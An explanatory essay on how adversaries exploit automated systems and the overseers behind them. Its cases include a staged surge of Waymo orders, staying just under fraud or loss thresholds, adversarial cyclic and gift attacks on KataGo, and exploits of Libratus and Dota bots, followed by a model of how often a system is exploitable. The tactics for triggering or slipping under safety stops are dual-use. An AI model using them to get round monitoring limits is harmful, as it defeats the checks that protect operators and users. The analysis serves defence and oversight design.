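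The power cut was unplanned, but a crowd can also produce a surge on purpose. In July 2025, Riley Walz, a San Francisco prankster, gathered 50 people on a long dead-end street at dusk, where they all ordered a Waymo at once. Nobody got in. Each person paid a $5 no-show fee, according to SFist's *50 Waymos sent to dead end SF street* (2025), for a total of about $250. The cars left after about ten minutes, Walz wrote in a post quoted in Futurism's *End of the Road*. Waymo disabled rides until the next morning, according to Hong's *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos* (2026).

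Walz called it a denial-of-service attack, which means flooding a service with requests so that real customers cannot use it. The prank tied up cars, but there is no sign that it overwhelmed the remote agents. Together, though, the two events suggest that an attacker could overwhelm a small team by making many machines request help at once, without having to fool any of the agents. In the example above, the agents can handle 90 more requests a minute, and anything beyond that makes every car wait longer, including those with urgent requests.

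The same problem can arise wherever a few people handle the cases that a machine refers to them. A thief might send a bank hundreds of suspicious-looking small payments, lose most of them, and still gain if the reviewers give a large one less attention as a result.

Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run self-driving vehicles about their remote staff. None disclosed how often those staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), so outsiders cannot estimate λ or tell how close these teams are to their limit.

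Designers can sort the requests as well as hire more people. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo told the city that it had set up a kind of triage for operational problems. A surge can also serve as an alarm. Fifty orders for one dead-end street are easy to recognize as a single event, and one person could handle them all with one decision if the software groups them before they reach the queue.

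### Setting off a stop, or staying below it

Walz's prank also shows that a stop can give an attacker what they want. Closing the service for the night protected the cars but denied rides to customers, which is the aim of a denial-of-service attack. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco had used traffic cones to immobilize robotaxis (Fortune, 2023). This worked because the cars were cautious. A car that ignored strange objects would have been harder to stop but much more dangerous.

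Trading pauses can be easy to set off too. FX Markets' *Fat-finger error halts yen trading on CME* reports that one mistaken order halted trading in Japanese yen futures for five seconds. A trader who would profit from a halt could in principle place such an order deliberately.

The usual reply is to make each stop short and narrow, so that an attacker gains little by triggering it. A five-second pause in one contract does much less harm than closing the exchange. A taxi company could refuse orders from one street, or from the accounts involved, and keep serving everyone else. But narrow stops can be avoided, as happened when trading in Accenture's shares moved to exchanges that had not paused. Designers therefore face a tradeoff, because widening a stop makes it harder to avoid but gives an attacker more reason to trigger it.

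An opponent who knows the threshold can stay just below it. A thief, for example, can keep each payment smaller than the amount that triggers a hold. This can also happen by accident, as in 2010, when the Dow's fall stopped just short of the level that would have halted trading.

Limits on totals are harder to avoid. The European regulation requires price limits for each order and over a period of time, and limits on the firm's overall position. Suppose a trading firm disables a program whenever it loses $10,000 in a day, and reviews its trades every five trading days. An exploiter who stays just under the limit can take at most about $50,000 before the review, however fast the trades are. This protects the firm even if it notices nothing before then, as long as it measures its losses correctly and can afford to lose $50,000.

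A daily loss limit has to be high enough that ordinary bad days don't trigger it. Timber Hill's pricing program lost about 3,000 kroner a day to the two Norwegian traders, too little to reach any daily limit a large firm would set. A limit on the total loss in each rarely traded share might have caught them after a few weeks.

### When stopping is the danger

All these devices depend on a stopped system doing less harm than a running one. This is nearly always true for payments, but a car that stops in the middle of an intersection may do more harm than one that keeps moving.

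The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) after the San Francisco blackout that self-driving cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes on the day of the blackout, according to the SFCTA's summary of a city hearing in March 2026. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had told a state regulator in January that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The SFCTA's count of at least three fits that description, but delaying even one ambulance can be fatal.

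Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure". That seems right for an individual car. When one car can't determine how to proceed, it is reasonable for it to stop and request help if other drivers can go around it. This becomes dangerous when hundreds of cars do it at once and the answers are slow to arrive.

Trading has a milder version of the problem. A firm that stops partway through a complicated set of trades may hold one half of a position without the half meant to offset it, and a large firm that suddenly stops trading can disturb the market for everyone. The European regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions, and uses the term "orderly withdrawal" for this.

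Designers of driverless cars can similarly replace "stop" with a safer last step. When Waymo paused its service during the blackout, it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. A car parked at the curb is a nuisance at most. But the car has to be able to reach the curb, and one waiting in a queue for permission to cross an intersection has already stopped in the road.

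Waymo also responded by having its cars ask for help less often. In a regional outage, the company can now send an instruction to the whole fleet so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", product director Chinmay Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Fraud analysts similarly write rules for a whole class of payments. One person makes one decision with some time to think, and nobody has to answer 1,500 separate questions. But a mistake in the instruction could affect every car at once, with no agent looking at the individual intersection.

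The instruction also has to reach the cars. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford's law school, points out that if the blackout had taken down all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote help. Its author and the law professor Matt Wansley had called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. A car needs a built-in rule for what to do when remote help is unavailable, and its designers have to choose that rule long before they know which emergency the car will face.

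Waymo acted earlier when a storm reached the Bay Area on November 18, 2026. It tracked the forecast, reduced the number of cars on the road and then paused the service at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). But people had time to decide on the smaller fleet while the streets were still dry, and the cars they kept in the depot could not block an intersection or need an agent's help.

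## Whether repairs hold against an opponent who keeps searching

Pauses and limits reduce the harm a weakness can do, but the weakness remains until somebody repairs the system. An adaptive opponent then looks for another, so the value of a repair depends partly on how long that search takes. The public record on KataGo is unusually good because researchers have attacked several repaired versions and published how much compute the attacks took.

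### A rule against passing

The simplest repair was Wang and colleagues' rule against premature passing. It allowed KataGo to pass only when all its remaining moves lay inside territory it already held securely. The attacker that relied on premature passing then lost all 1,000 test games.

The rule probably weakened KataGo slightly. With 2,048 visits each, the patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against an unpatched copy.

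The next exploit took more computation to find. Training the passing attacker had taken about 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for one day). An early version of the cyclic attacker needed 164 GPU-days before it could beat KataGo playing without search, and the finished version took 2,223.

Wang and colleagues checked that none of the cyclic attacker's wins relied on the passing trick. The passing rule held because passing is a single action, and ordinary code can check exactly when it is safe. But the rule did not fix KataGo's trouble with rings, which turned out to be a much more serious weakness.

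Restrictions on passing can also backfire. Tseng and colleagues later trained an attacker that passed on its first few moves. When the attacker played Black, KataGo could have won immediately by passing too, because White gets extra points for moving second. But a KataGo setting that discourages early passes kept it from doing so. The researchers think that without this setting, their training would probably have found some other cyclic attack.

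### Retraining on known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its practice games to start from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. They later added ring positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The May 2023 network hardly ever lost to the original attacker, but a retrained version of the attacker won 47% of 400 games against it at 4,096 visits.

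Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks. The one from December 2023 had trained on rings for a full year, but when playing at 4,096 visits it lost 65% of its games to a retrained cyclic attacker. At 512 visits, it lost 91% to an attacker using a new method, which the researchers call the gift attack.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the same cyclic attacker won 3% of games at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. The researchers then trained another attacker, which built a larger, more elongated ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

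| KataGo network | Attack | Games KataGo lost | Additional training for the attack | Attacker's total training as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 47% at 4,096 visits | 1,155 GPU-days | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 65% at 4,096 visits | 1,098 GPU-days | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits | 1,697 GPU-days | 6% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits | 293 GPU-days | 9% |

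The last column includes the training of the earlier attackers that each attacker was developed from. An opponent who already has a working attack needs only the additional training, and the amount needed did not rise as KataGo trained more on rings. The attack on the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, or about 0.7% of KataGo's total training, and the attacker was still improving when the researchers stopped. They suspect that the previous cyclic attacker took longer partly because of its drawn-out training schedule.

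Retraining made KataGo harder to exploit when it searched deeply. The original attacker had won 72% of games against the 2022 network even at 10 million visits. The retrained cyclic attacker won 27% against the December 2023 network, even though that network used only 65,536 visits. It also built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which the researchers take as a sign that fewer variations still worked. But the attacker that used the larger ring did better, winning 56% of games against the May 2024 network at the same number of visits.

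In the gift attack, which uses no ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. Many versions of Go's rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position. Here that rule blocks the recapture, and a dead group of the attacker's stones comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker for the moves the rule forbids. But the rule hardly ever matters in ordinary games, so training did little to teach the network when it does.

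When Tseng and colleagues reported the gift attack, David Wu examined older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. The attacker with the larger ring also beat older networks. So both weaknesses had probably existed for some time, and the repairs against the original cyclic attack had not removed them.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether repeated repairs would eventually leave no attacks that worked. They started with the 2022 network that had lost to the original attacker and trained it until its results against that attacker stopped improving. It played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the repaired network, and alternated in this way for nine rounds.

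Each repair worked against the attack it was meant to stop. At 256 visits, the repaired network soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker, and it still beat the attackers from earlier rounds. It seldom won every game, even though these attackers play Go poorly.

The final network was still exploitable. The attacker from the ninth round beat it in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained two attackers without any games against the intermediate networks, much as an outsider would have to. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Training the one that won 81% took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final network.

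All these attackers relied on rings. The rings differed in size, location and the shape of the stones inside them, but Tseng and colleagues say a person who knew how to beat one attack would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as many. In the fourth round, the repair took eight GPU-days and the attack that followed took 1,195, although the researchers suspect that a better training schedule would have shortened that attack by about a third.

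Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, although these figures seem to favor the defender. Which side has the advantage depends on the defender's goal. A defender who waits for each attack only has to make the repair, but suffers losses until it is ready. To fix weaknesses before an opponent uses them, the defender also has to search for them.

Repair was also easier in the experiment than it would usually be, because the defender could train against a copy of the attacker. An overseer typically has only a record of the games or payments that went wrong.

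The repaired network had also become weaker at ordinary Go. The original 2022 network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. An operator whose opponents are nearly all honest could be worse off with the repaired network, unless exploitation does great harm.

### Changing the network's design

Using a different kind of network, rather than training on more examples, also failed to stop an attacker that kept training. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer and estimate that it plays at the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits. Without any retraining, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it when the program used 512 visits. After about 409 GPU-days of additional training, the attacker won 78% of games even when the program used 65,536 visits.

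Those results are weaker evidence about transformers in general than they appear. The researchers trained their program for only 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of KataGo's training, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network, ResTNet, alternates layers that process neighboring points with transformer layers that can take in the whole board. They trained it and a conventional network of the same depth on a million human games. Each then played the original cyclic attacker 720 times, starting from positions that already contained a ring. The conventional network lost 70% of these games and ResTNet lost 24%.

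ResTNet's design appears to help, since both networks had learned from the same games. But the attacker had never trained against ResTNet and still won almost a quarter of their games. KataGo's May 2023 network had done even better against the original attacker before Wang and colleagues retrained that attacker, so ResTNet's result is little evidence of how it would fare against an opponent that adapts.

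KataGo has changed a good deal since the May 2024 network. Its training site announced a larger, very strong network in April 2026. AI Sensei, a service that analyzes Go games, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that KataGo released transformer-based networks later that year and that they misread complicated fights less often.

None of the attacks described above targeted these networks. Their high ratings are weak evidence that they would resist such attacks, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks. The project uses a variety of networks to keep rock-paper-scissors results from distorting the ratings, but if all of them misjudge the same rings, none is likely to expose the weakness in another.

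In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved.

### Why one attack is cheaper to fix than a whole class

A defender who knows the attack knows what to train the network on. The network's evaluations have to change only for positions like those in the attack, and in the nine-round experiment this took between 8 and 85 GPU-days.

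A repair fixes the whole class only if the system handles every dangerous ring correctly, including rings that nobody has tried. Wu explains that the outcome of a race to capture depends on how many liberties each group has, which liberties the groups share, how large their eyes are, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. Each new factor multiplies the number of cases.

If ten such factors matter and each can take three values, there are 59,049 combinations. KataGo's volunteers contributed about 133,000 training games in one week of 2026. If 0.3% of those started from ring positions, KataGo would practice about 400 such games a week and would need nearly three years to see every combination once. It doesn't need to see them all, because practice on one ring helps with similar ones, but the new attacks suggest that this benefit is limited.

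Wu says that a person can often grasp the idea from a few examples, while a network needs enough examples to cover most of the variations. Even then, the network may fail on an unusual combination of them, which a search program can find.

An exact rule can block a whole class of attacks at once, as the rule against early passing did. Writing one for rings is much harder. Ordinary code can count a ring's liberties, but whether the ring will survive depends on the fight around it, and the system relies on the network to judge such fights.

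### Overnight repairs in poker

In one poker match, repairs kept up with the opponents. In January 2017, the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over 20 days. Its creators, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, described it in *Science* the following year.

Players can bet almost any amount in this form of poker, so Libratus could not prepare a response to every bet. Early in a hand, it treated an unfamiliar bet as the nearest size it had prepared for. The professionals looked for bet sizes that it handled badly. Each night, Libratus identified the gaps they had used most that day and calculated responses to fill them. Sandholm said it fixed the top three each night. Libratus finished about $1.77 million ahead in chips.

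Libratus was easier to repair than KataGo. It could list the bet sizes for which it had no prepared response and rank them by how often the professionals used them, whereas there is no list of the rings KataGo misjudges. Libratus also calculated its new responses to be hard for any opponent to exploit, not just to beat the professionals' latest tactic. Wang and colleagues consider the family of methods behind this approach promising for defense, but difficult to apply to games with as many possible positions as Go.

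The professionals were also much less thorough than a search program. They could not run a private copy of Libratus, and the four of them played only 120,000 hands in total. The match therefore shows that nightly repairs can keep pace with a few skilled people for three weeks. It is unclear how much the repairs contributed to the win, because no unrepaired version played for comparison.

### A thousand games against the public

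OpenAI's experience with the video game Dota 2 shows how much the number of opponents can matter. In August 2017, the company tested a one-on-one bot against professionals. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that one of them, Pajkatt, won a game by buying an item the bot had not trained with. The developers added the item to its training, and two days later a new version won all ten games against another professional, Arteezy.

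OpenAI also let visitors at a tournament try to beat the bot any way they liked. In more than 1,000 games, they found three kinds of exploit. In one, the player led a crowd of computer-controlled soldiers on a long chase while the bot's tower slowly fell. OpenAI thought it could fix these exploits much as it had fixed the problem with Pajkatt's item, but it could make each repair only after a player had revealed the weakness.

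A later system, OpenAI Five, controlled a full team of five characters. OpenAI let the public play against it for four days in April 2019, and it lost only 42 of 7,257 competitive games, according to the company's 2019 paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Twenty-nine teams won those 42 games, so only 13 of the wins came from teams that had already beaten it. These results show little sign of an exploit that many players could repeat, but the teams had only four days to search for one, and few were as skilled as professional teams.

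### How much of the time a system is exploitable

A simple model puts the speed of repair and the speed of search together. Suppose an opponent needs D days to find an exploit and then uses it for R days until the overseers repair the system. The opponent then starts searching again. Each cycle lasts R + D days, and the system is exploitable for R of them, so the share of time it is exploitable is

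R / (R + D).

If R and D vary from cycle to cycle, their averages determine the long-run share. The share depends only on the ratio between them, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the opponent's search time.

The model assumes one opponent, who stops searching while an exploit still works. It also assumes that each repair closes the exploit completely and that the next search takes about as long as the last.

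A real opponent may keep searching all the time. If discoveries come at random, once every D days on average, and each exploit works for R days, several can be open at once. The share of time with at least one open exploit is then

1 − e^(−R/D).

The table uses a repair time of three days.

| Days to find the next exploit (D) | Share of time exploitable, if the search stops during use | Share of time exploitable, if the search never stops |
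|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9% | 10% |
| 10 | 23% | 26% |
| 3 | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 75% | 95% |

Overlap matters little when exploits are hard to find, but a lot when they are easy to find. An opponent can also save exploits for later. With five saved exploits that each take three days to repair, the opponent could exploit the system for 15 days without a break. Saving exploits is possible in practice, since KataGo's December 2023 network was vulnerable to both a cyclic attack and the gift attack.

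An exploit is found sooner when more opponents are searching. If 30 people search independently and each would need 30 days on average, one of them will find an exploit after about a day, and the share of time the system is exploitable rises from 9% to 75%. The same system can therefore do well against a few professionals and badly once the public gets access.

The share also doesn't measure how much the opponent gains. If losses are limited to $10,000 a day, a system that is exploitable 75% of the time loses at most $7,500 a day on average, compared with about $900 if it is exploitable 9% of the time. An opponent who takes less each day may go unnoticed for longer, which increases R.

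In KataGo's case, the estimated share of time the program is exploitable depends heavily on who makes the repairs. In the nine-round experiment, repairs took 282 GPU-days and attacks took 5,114. If both sides had used the same number of chips and the defender had always responded at once, the program would have been exploitable about 5% of the time. In the public project, the developers added the new attack positions in February 2024, and Tseng and colleagues tested the repaired network about three months later, in May. With 100 chips working at full efficiency, an opponent could have completed the 293 GPU-days of training for the next attack in about three days. If every repair took three months and every attack three days, KataGo would be exploitable about 97% of the time.

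The repair may have taken effect before May, so 97% is probably too high. KataGo is also a volunteer project that loses no money when someone beats it, and Wu told Go Magic that maintaining it takes an hour or two most weeks. A bank would have good reason to respond faster. But the comparison suggests that much of the exposure comes from the time before a repair begins, which overseers can shorten even if they can't fix the whole class of attacks.

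Overseers can measure R from their own records, but they have to estimate D, and a failed search is a poor guide to it. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked. One of the attackers trained against the final network of the nine-round experiment stalled at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, and Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether more training would have produced a similar leap. If a company attacks its own system for a month without success, a different starting point or a little more time might still turn up an exploit.
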